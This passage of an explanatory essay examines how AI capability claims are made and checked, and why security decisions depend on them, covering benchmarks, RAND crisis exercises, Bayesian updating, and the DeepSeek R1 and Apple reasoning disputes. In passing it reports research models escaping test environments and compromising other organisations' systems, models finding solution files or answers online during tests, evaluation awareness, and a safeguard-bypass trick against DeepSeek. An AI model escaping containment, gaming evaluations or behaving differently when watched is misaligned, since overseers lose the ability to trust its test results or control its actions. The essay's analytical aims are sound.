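# How to make AI capability claims easier to check, and why security decisions depend on it

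## What AI capability claims are and why they are disputed

An AI capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a certain kind of task at a certain level. Examples are "This model answers graduate-level science questions as well as a specialist" and "Language models cannot diagnose patients." Developers make such claims when they release a product, researchers make them in papers, and governments make them when deciding what to buy, restrict or defend against. A claim is contested when informed people disagree about it because the available evidence does not settle it. How long it stays contested depends on the scientific ecosystem, meaning the people, institutions, rules and incentives through which claims about AI are made, checked and corrected.

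In August 2026 *Science* published an editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?*, by Thorsten Holz, scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. Holz wrote that the most important findings about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) are also the hardest to verify, because much of the information stays inside the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gave the companies credit for reporting this, and added that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. That may be slightly too strong, since the compromised organisations hold some records of their own, though these would hardly show which model was involved or what its developer had set it to do.

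AI capability claims are disputed partly because people disagree about what it means to say that a model "can" do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up this account. Testers cannot directly observe this competence, only the model's performance on a given occasion. A model that refuses a question for safety reasons or misreads a badly worded instruction has performed badly but may still be competent.

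### Four kinds of claim

The narrowest kind of capability claim is a test score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, averaged over 25 trials (quoted in Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). People usually dispute what such a score implies, and seldom the score itself.

A demonstration is a claim that a system did something impressive at least once. It does not show how often the system fails or how much people helped. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports doubts about calling the AI the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. Mathematical results are easier to check. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting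 More Powerful* points out that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems with machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes. But a proof shows only that the result is right, not how many attempts failed before it.

Some claims go further and describe effects in the world, such as doctors diagnosing better or attackers breaking in faster with a model's help. The direct way to test such a claim is an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Strong experiments of any sort are scarce. A review that Gringras and Salahshoor cite found nineteen prospective randomised controlled trials among 4,609 articles evaluating language models in medicine.

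The last kind of claim is a forecast, which no test available today can settle. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, the data scientist Thais (2024) recalls that Elon Musk said in 2015 that self-driving was almost a solved problem, then had to qualify the claim repeatedly. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as versatile as a person) rest on little more than speculation. Readers can still ask for a forecaster's reasons and track record.

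Claims that AI *cannot* do something need as much evidence as claims that it can, and often have as little. A single success shows that a task is possible, but a failure shows only that a particular model, set up in a particular way, did not manage it. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested named language models. They compared each paper's main model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. In the median paper, the model scored 10.45 points below the best one, a gap roughly 30% larger than the one separating Claude Opus 4.5 from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a class. A claim that "AI cannot do X" may therefore rest on an old or cheap model tried in one configuration.

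The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers give no test date, so the study usually assumed one 180 days before publication; among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The study also didn't rerun any tests, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures a newer model would have turned into successes. Its hypothesis was that papers with negative conclusions would use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but it found no such difference (an estimate of −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to +0.20). Outdated models are a problem across the literature, so they are no special reason to dismiss the sceptics.

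### How testers measure a model

Most capability evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes the testing procedure in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). The tester first writes down the purpose of the test and the exact ability to be measured, then looks for a benchmark that fits both. The benchmark also has to be difficult enough, because it can't separate the leading models if they all already score near the top.

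The next step is elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts to draw out a system's best performance. Testers try several wordings, vary how much the model reasons before answering, and record the effect of each change. As a starting point, the Network advises them to split the questions into separate sets, with two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the set-up and 20–30% for the final score. Tuning on the same questions that produce the reported score fits the set-up to those questions, which the Network counts among the most common and consequential mistakes.

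Scoring can be mechanical, as with multiple-choice answers. For open-ended answers, testers often have a second language model grade the output against written criteria, and they should compare its grades with human ones on a sample. They also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. Under the pass@k rule, a task counts as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its expected score on that task is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2, one attempt gives 20% and ten attempts give about 89%. Both figures are valid, but readers need to know *k* to interpret them.

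Even a careful score is an inference about capability and no direct reading of it, argue Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, drawing on the theory of educational testing. The usual practice of averaging correct answers treats each observed result as true ability plus random error, and random error shrinks as questions accumulate. For AI systems they propose something closer to

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

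where φᵢ is the observed result on question *i*, θᵢ the underlying ability on that question and εᵢ the random error. The terms in between are systematic shifts from the wording of the question (xᵢ), the model's settings (h) and the surrounding context (c). A setting that stays fixed through the whole test can push every result the same way, so a longer test does not remove its effect.

### Five sources of dispute

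Some claims are too vague to be right or wrong. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that members of Congress and security experts at a January meeting broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious risks, although the concept of AGI is contested. A speaker in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* warned that technical and policy people often use the same terms with different meanings. Girven describes a RAND crisis exercise in which officials had to respond to a company's claim that it had reached AGI.

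Often a claim is worded clearly enough but omits the test conditions. Of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied. To show how much settings might matter, Gringras and Salahshoor started with the 80.8% score on SWE-Bench Verified and worked down through nine cheaper or cruder configurations to 9.9%. Three of the nine steps also swap in an older model and the other six are estimates, so the exercise illustrates a possible effect but does not measure it.

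A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and reviewers have checked hundreds of benchmarks for failures of it. Thais cites an early language model, BERT, whose good results on a test of argument comprehension came from statistical quirks in the questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also inflate a score. Loopholes can too, and the Network's guide mentions models that searched for the answers online or found solution files in the test environment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. It may change the model's behaviour in either direction, and a model that never mentions the test may still have detected it. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks,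 considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Capability claims are also hard to check when outsiders cannot use the model. In spring 2026, researchers at Holz's institute and elsewhere wanted to examine the hacking abilities of two new models. They commissioned tests from Anthropic and OpenAI because Anthropic's Mythos, at least, was not open to the public, according to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026). Publishing everything would not be a sensible solution, because many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts. Some are information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm, such as a working recipe for an attack.

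Finally, whoever makes a claim usually gains if people believe it. Thais describes a research culture in which plentiful private money and short deadlines reward exaggeration, and cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet because it wanted to use the results in its marketing. A warning that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise the model, and critics can build a reputation on its failures. Such interests are a reason to check a claim, but they aren't evidence that it is false.

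Thais defines "AI hype" in a way that fits this distinction, as performance claims, capability narratives and system descriptions that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For Thais, empirical support means well-designed and reproducible research, results that hold beyond the original experiment, and exact language, so that a high multiple-choice score is not described as "language understanding". A claim is hype if it lacks support when it is made, even if it later turns out to be true. Thais is concerned with overestimates, but the definition also fits unsupported claims that AI will never do something.

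### Who does the checking

Developers have the models, the records of what the models did and the money for large tests, so most first-hand evidence comes from them. Universities supply methods and criticism. For example, Princeton researchers sent the US standards agency NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). But academic work lags behind new models. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026 was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

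An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests a system but is not part of its developer. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether AI could pose catastrophic risks, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times (2026). Such organizations can sometimes see what universities cannot, but they need the developer's cooperation.

Journals and conferences provide peer review and sometimes require disclosure. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that *Science* requires authors to share data and code and has worked with a company called DataSeer to check whether they comply. Sharing this material allows others to reproduce a result, which means getting it again with the original model, data and code. Replication is a stronger test because it uses new data, methods or investigators to test the same claim. A result can be reproducible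 but fail to replicate if the original questions happened to suit the model.

Government institutes can write common evaluation methods and keep test data that no developer has seen. NIST has begun a programme that keeps such data and will start with models that interpret images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

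The press decides which claims most people hear, and in what form. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini does badly at diagnosis without a reasoning mode, tools or web search. In their example, a newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. Journalists do better when they can question someone with no product to sell. The Science Media Center Germany gave them that chance in *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), a briefing on language models with three academic researchers.

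### Five signs of a healthy ecosystem

Counting can partly show whether these checks work. The five measures below are this reference's own proposals, and only the first has a rough baseline.

1. *The share of claims reported in enough detail to rerun.* For academic papers, the 1.18% that disclosed every applicable setting is a starting figure. It rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026. The true share is probably lower, since a rerun may also need the data and code.

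2. *The time from a claim to its first outside check.* The count should include claims that nobody has checked yet. An average over completed checks alone would look best where outsiders test only the easy cases.

3. *The share of checks done without a financial tie.* Fees, grants, shares and free computing from the developer all count as ties. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a testing body that the leading companies would fund, and the commentary in Tech Policy Press objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Its tests would count as tied here, however good they were. A high share is no comfort if the untied checkers never get to see the models.

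4. *The rate of public correction.* A bare count of corrections misleads, because it rises with honesty and also with error. The better figure is the share of claims contradicted by an outside check that the claimant then publicly amended or withdrew.

5. *The publication of negative results.* These include failed replications and uplift studies in which the AI made no difference. Unpublished results are invisible, so this yardstick depends on preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before they collect data and others can later compare the plan with what appeared. Gringras and Salahshoor did this, and it is why readers know that their prediction about negative papers failed.

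## Why security decisions depend on the quality of the evidence

Governments sometimes have to act on a capability claim before anyone outside the developer has checked it. The RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, has been rehearsing this situation with policymakers, researchers and industry leaders in a series of two-hour crisis exercises. In one exercise, Two Moonshots, players are given two claims about AGI and asked what the President should do.

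### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise. In the opening turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. Then a leading US company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct state support. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants recommend a course of action to the President.

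Real events have come fairly close to both halves of the scenario. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the US think tank SCSP, urged the government to fund several AGI "moonshots" at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They based this request partly on the claim that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. IFP, another think tank, examined the argument and found empirical support for the weaker claim that progress toward full automation was rapid.

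Participants in Two Moonshots had to judge whether the company's claim and the Chinese claim were true. The company made its claim openly, while the Chinese claim was implicit in the deadline, since a twelve-month programme is alarming mainly if AGI is achievable in about that time. Participants also debated what was holding AI companies back, and often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation. They disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a durable advantage, and wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly.

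The participants' recommendations depended on these judgements. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried mostly about falling behind China wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. How much time people thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, so two participants could both believe the company's claims and still disagree about how urgent the situation was. Better evidence would have settled only some of these disagreements, because a test can show whether a system does what the company says, but not how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead.

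Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. In Girven's account China announces its programme, but in the report US intelligence uncovers it. The difference matters when judging the claim, because a government may announce a deadline to impress its rivals, while intelligence about a secret decision is only as believable as the agency's sources.

It is less clear who would verify the claims. The takeaways that Predd and colleagues list concern the government and its relations with AI companies, and do not mention university researchers or independent testers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, describes players who wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly. Many noted that the talent is mostly in the private sector, so the government might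 need the AI companies' help. In Two Moonshots, this would mean asking the company that made the claim, or its competitors, to check it. Researchers without a stake in the answer would then be valuable, if they had access.

The exercises are small, with groups of ten to sixteen players who need no preparation and risk nothing. Smith and colleagues present the format as a way to find out which questions matter in a poorly understood problem. It cannot predict what a real President would do. Still, the same pattern appeared in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, where players faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system.

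### What each error costs

A government that believes a false claim about AI may waste money. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with eighteen experts, most of them current or former senior officials, points out that a country can invest too much in the wrong path and end up weaker than rivals that chose better. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, a Council on Foreign Relations article about the Pentagon, Panter warns that militaries that expect too much of a technology grow overconfident or build new vulnerabilities into their forces. Some companies, for example, have marketed language models as able to replace human intelligence analysts immediately. Such claims often leave out that the models tend to invent facts and need large, clean and secure datasets, which the Pentagon often lacks.

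Racing is a worse mistake, because rivals respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that if countries raced all-out to AGI because they expected an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, the race would pose serious security risks for the United States itself. Expecting that advantage is enough to make countries race, even if it doesn't exist.

The worst case is a preventive attack, in which a state uses force to halt a rival's progress before the rival becomes too strong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, RAND's Karl Mueller writes that such an attack could respond to "real or imagined" progress. It might target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, using anything from missiles to sabotage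 and assassination. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about how close AGI is, and what it would do, matter more to stability than the facts.

Such beliefs could be badly wrong. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming first strike against a state with well-protected nuclear forces, because the defender can hide, move and randomise its weapons and the attacker can't test the plan beforehand. If Fearon is right, a state that attacked because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent would be starting a war over a threat that didn't exist.

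Disbelieving a true claim, by contrast, leaves a government open to surprise. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Such a model could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence. A government that dismissed the announcement as marketing would lose time it could have used to repair its systems.

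Military hardware has much longer lead times. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken about a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold figure is hypothetical, and Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. But if a navy waited until the effect was obvious, it would already have built the submarines.

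Alarming claims can also lead a military to underestimate what AI is good for. Panter discusses several studies in which off-the-shelf language models handling international crises escalated unpredictably and often ended in nuclear war. Panter and a co-author found that simple changes to the prompt, such as telling the model to be cautious, significantly reduced escalation, and they conclude that the alarm is overblown. Their result shows that the original finding depended on how the models were prompted. But if two words in a prompt can change how readily a model escalates, a careless prompt could also make escalation more likely.

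Indecision also carries risks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Pruet and colleagues that the problem is "massive uncertainty". Decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. As long as scientists do not know whether AI could quickly undermine existing defences, expensive preparations look premature. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the resulting inaction may have created a period of "false stability".

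### How much a signal should change a belief

A simple example shows how to work out the value of better evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a system with some dangerous capability. The chance that the company would announce success is 90% if it had the system and 30% if it did not, because it had misread its results or wanted investors.

Out of 1,000 such companies, the claim would be true of 100, and 90 of those would announce it. It would be false of the other 900, and 270 of those would also announce it. So 90 of the 360 companies making the announcement, or 25%, would be right. The announcement should therefore raise the official's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 25%.

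Now an independent evaluator tests all 360 claims. The test passes true claims 90% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. On average, 81 of the 90 true claims pass, along with 13.5 of the 270 false ones. A pass raises the official's confidence that a claim is true to 81/94.5, or about 86%, and a fail lowers it to 9/265.5, or about 3%.

The test is more persuasive than the announcement because false claims rarely pass it. In general, a signal multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

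odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | true) / P(signal | false)

The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for the announcement and 0.9/0.05 = 18 for a passed test. Multiplying the official's starting odds of 1:9 by 3 gives 1:3 after the announcement, and multiplying by 18 then gives 6:1 after the test. Officials with different starting odds can use the same ratios.

| Belief at the start | After the announcement | After a failed test | After a passed test | After a second, independent pass |
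|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.3% | 35% | 91% |
| 10% | 25% | 3% | 86% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 24% | 98% | 99.9% |

After one passed test, a sceptic who started at 1% is at 35% and an optimist who started at 50% is at 98%, so they may still want very different policies. Passing a second test brings them close together if its errors are independent of the first's. This is a strong practical reason to replicate tests when a government is divided.

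A healthier scientific ecosystem makes signals more informative, mostly by making them less common when a claim is false. Suppose companies expected outsiders to check their claims and publicise the failures, and this cut the chance of a false announcement from 0.3 to 0.05. The announcement alone would then raise the official's belief from 10% to 67%, before anyone had run a test. By contrast, if a company could choose the test, or had trained its model on the questions, false claims might pass half the time, and a pass would raise the official's belief from 25% to only about 38%.

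Silence can also be evidence. In the example, a company with the capability stays silent only 10% of the time, so silence should lower the official's belief from 10% to under 2%. A secret state programme would stay silent whether or not it had succeeded, so its silence should barely change the official's belief. Companies can stay silent too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that disclosure rules do not cover most of the information about how far AI companies have automated their own research, so outsiders see only what the companies volunteer.

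The probabilities here are invented, and officials will seldom know the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the test does not share the company's mistakes. If a leaked benchmark misled a company about its own system, that system would probably also pass an outside test that used the same questions. Even an excellent test of the system would not have shown the Two Moonshots players whether a lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for that question, distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages.

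### Whether clearer evidence prevents conflict

The argument so far has assumed that a better-informed government is a safer one, a view Sarah Kreps comes close to defending in the RAND and Perry World House collection. Kreps sees the main danger as a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. Her argument rests on what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot tell whether a rival's measures are defensive assumes the worst and arms itself, which frightens the rival in turn. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under such uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons because there are no missiles to count and progress is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. Kreps concludes that a faster and more transparent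 race could be more stable than a slow and secretive one.

Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger. Competition tempts companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. The strategic situation could also change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first, even with incomplete information.

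Kreps and Brundage disagree less about evidence than it seems. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, so in Kreps's argument stability comes mostly from transparency and only partly from speed. Brundage gives a reason to doubt that speed and transparency go together. AI companies' reports on new models typically describe external testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage allows that better-organised testing may explain part of the change. But if competition explains the rest, a faster race will produce worse evidence, and Kreps's fast and transparent race may not be possible. Kreps also concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not.

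Kreps and Brundage disagree about how long the dangerous period will last. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Even with full transparency, clear evidence of a rival's lead could make war more likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when AGI development could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. The newsletter Import AI takes their findings to mean that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. On that reading, AI policy experts face a dilemma, because informing leaders about the technology may frighten them.

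A small model helps to show when this would happen. Let *b* be a state's belief that its rival is about to gain a decisive capability, *L* the loss it expects if that happens, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile when

*b* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *b* > *C*/(*sL*)

An outside test can prevent an attack or cause one, depending on the rival state's threshold for attacking, *C*/(*sL*). Suppose the rival is watching the company in the earlier example, whose announcement raises the rival's belief to 25%. If the threshold is 20%, the rival attacks after the announcement alone, and a test would prevent the attack in the roughly 74% of cases in which the company fails it. If the threshold is 50%, the rival does nothing after the announcement, but it attacks in the 26% of cases in which the company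 passes the test.

The threshold depends on what the state thinks AGI would do. Pruet and colleagues compare a case where AI's benefits grow gradually with one where a small lead suddenly brings decisive power. In the first, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. In the model, *L* is then so small that the threshold exceeds 100%, and no evidence about the rival's progress could justify an attack. In the second, *L* is large and the state is tempted to attack. By Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, *L* is lower for any state with a secure arsenal. So evidence about the consequences of a capability can reassure a rival even when evidence about the capability itself alarms it. Mueller accordingly advises the leader in the race not to oversell AGI's military potential, but doubts that the US government could do much to prevent overselling, since companies and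 individuals seeking investment have reasons to do it and are heard more widely.

Attacking is also difficult. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a proposal that great powers should deter each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, which makes *s* small or *C* enormous. The essay also argues that intelligence on a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for starting one. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence differently. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, but notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than those in the United States that language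 models will lead to superintelligence.

Good evidence may also embolden a country that is ahead. Pruet and colleagues warn that a clearer view of the situation can encourage adventurism by making victory look achievable, and Mueller adds that a state that already had AGI might attack to protect its lead. These risks are reasons to prepare for both mistaken assessments and accurate but alarming ones. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the US AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, which would lower *s* for any attacker, whatever it believed.

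### Whether leaders act on good evidence

Mueller thinks major wars usually owe a good deal to clever leaders who had reasonably good information and decided badly, and so is not optimistic about what information can do. Some officials interviewed for the OpenAI paper have a similar complaint about AI. One said the problem is a "visceral belief gap" rather than an information gap, meaning that people who have read the briefings still do not feel that the technology is real. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

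*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked or were working for the US government. Of those who gave both their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe and the level of risk they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above that level. In the foreword, Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey, write that the national security community has largely reached the right conclusion but that its institutions have not acted on it.

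The survey supports that conclusion only in part. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%. Institutions whose own experts disagree this much may be hesitating because the evidence is poor, not because they are ignoring it. The sources also overlap. Shanahan, who co-wrote this foreword, was interviewed for the OpenAI paper, as were RAND's president and one of the editors of the RAND and Perry World House collection. Agreement among these sources should therefore count for less than agreement among unconnected groups.

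The players in RAND's exercises responded to what they believed, which suggests that information matters, at least in a two-hour exercise with no careers at stake. Whether officials would respond as readily in a real crisis probably depends on preparation. Panter recommends that the Pentagon build its own capacity to test vendors' claims, introduce AI in stages so it can keep measuring the results, and train senior officials to judge the evidence they receive.

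## Four disputed claims and what it took to settle them

Between January 2025 and April 2026, four claims about AI drew wide attention before outsiders had checked them. They concerned the quality and cost of a Chinese model, the limits of machine reasoning, an espionage campaign, and a model's skill at hacking. For each claim, this section covers exactly what the claimant said and disclosed, who could check it, what they found, how long they took, and what others decided in the meantime.

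### DeepSeek R1 and the $5.6 million figure

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and claimed it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Many news reports added that R1 had cost less than $6 million to build. A week later investors sold shares in the companies that supply AI data centres. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

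The cost figure was for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek built R1, and came from a technical report DeepSeek published in December 2024. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote plainly that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, so investors were reacting to a claim it had not made in that report.

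Outsiders could test whether the chip-hours were plausible, because DeepSeek had also published the size of the model and of its training data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter (one of the numbers a model uses to process a given piece of text) for each token, or word fragment. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

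6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of the H800's top speed at 16-bit precision. Large training runs often reach that level, so the figure is believable. This calculation doesn't cover the rest of DeepSeek's spending. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated within days that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. The cost of turning V3 into R1 was unknown until September 2025, when DeepSeek reported it as $294,000 in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*.

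R1's quality was quicker to check because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. Nine days after the release, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a reasoning test with unpublished questions, reported that R1 had solved about 15% of them. That was close to OpenAI's o1 but below it, since o1 solved about 20% at its lowest reasoning setting and more at higher ones.

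Some governments moved almost as fast. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app at the end of January, and Australia barred it from government devices on 4 February. These decisions were about where users' data went, so they didn't depend on how good or cheap R1 was. In the American argument about chip exports, which did depend on that, some people took the low cost as proof that export controls had failed, and others took it as a reason to tighten them.

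An official evaluation came eight months after the release. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for federal testing of foreign AI systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) quoted the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes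 NIST, warning that relying on DeepSeek's models was "dangerous and shortsighted".

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the evaluation politics disguised as science and pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware or back door in the released models. His criticism is fairer to the headline than to the measurements. Ease of misuse is a real flaw, though it differs from a back door, and a low number of downloads is hardly a "shortcoming" of a model. The evaluation also could not settle the January dispute, because DeepSeek had compared R1 with o1, while CAISI compared it with later models from OpenAI and others, some released in August.

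CAISI's later work is easier to check because NIST published scores on the separate benchmarks, two of which use questions that model developers have not seen. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. On a public programming test, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, the scores were 44% and 78%. V4's drop may reflect a harder test rather than training on the public questions, since the American GPT-5.4 mini fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%. V4 also beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on two public mathematics competitions, so the eight-month gap depends on which tests go into the average.

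### Apple's claim that reasoning models collapse

The next dispute was over a claim about what AI could not do. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some ordinary language models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised step by step. The reasoning models did no better than the ordinary ones on easy puzzles, but did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to produce less reasoning, although they had room to continue.

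Many commentators took this to mean that language models cannot reason. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, asked whether it was a knockout blow. But Apple's researchers had published their prompts and the rules of their puzzles, and anyone with an account could use the models, so people who doubted the result could start checking it immediately.

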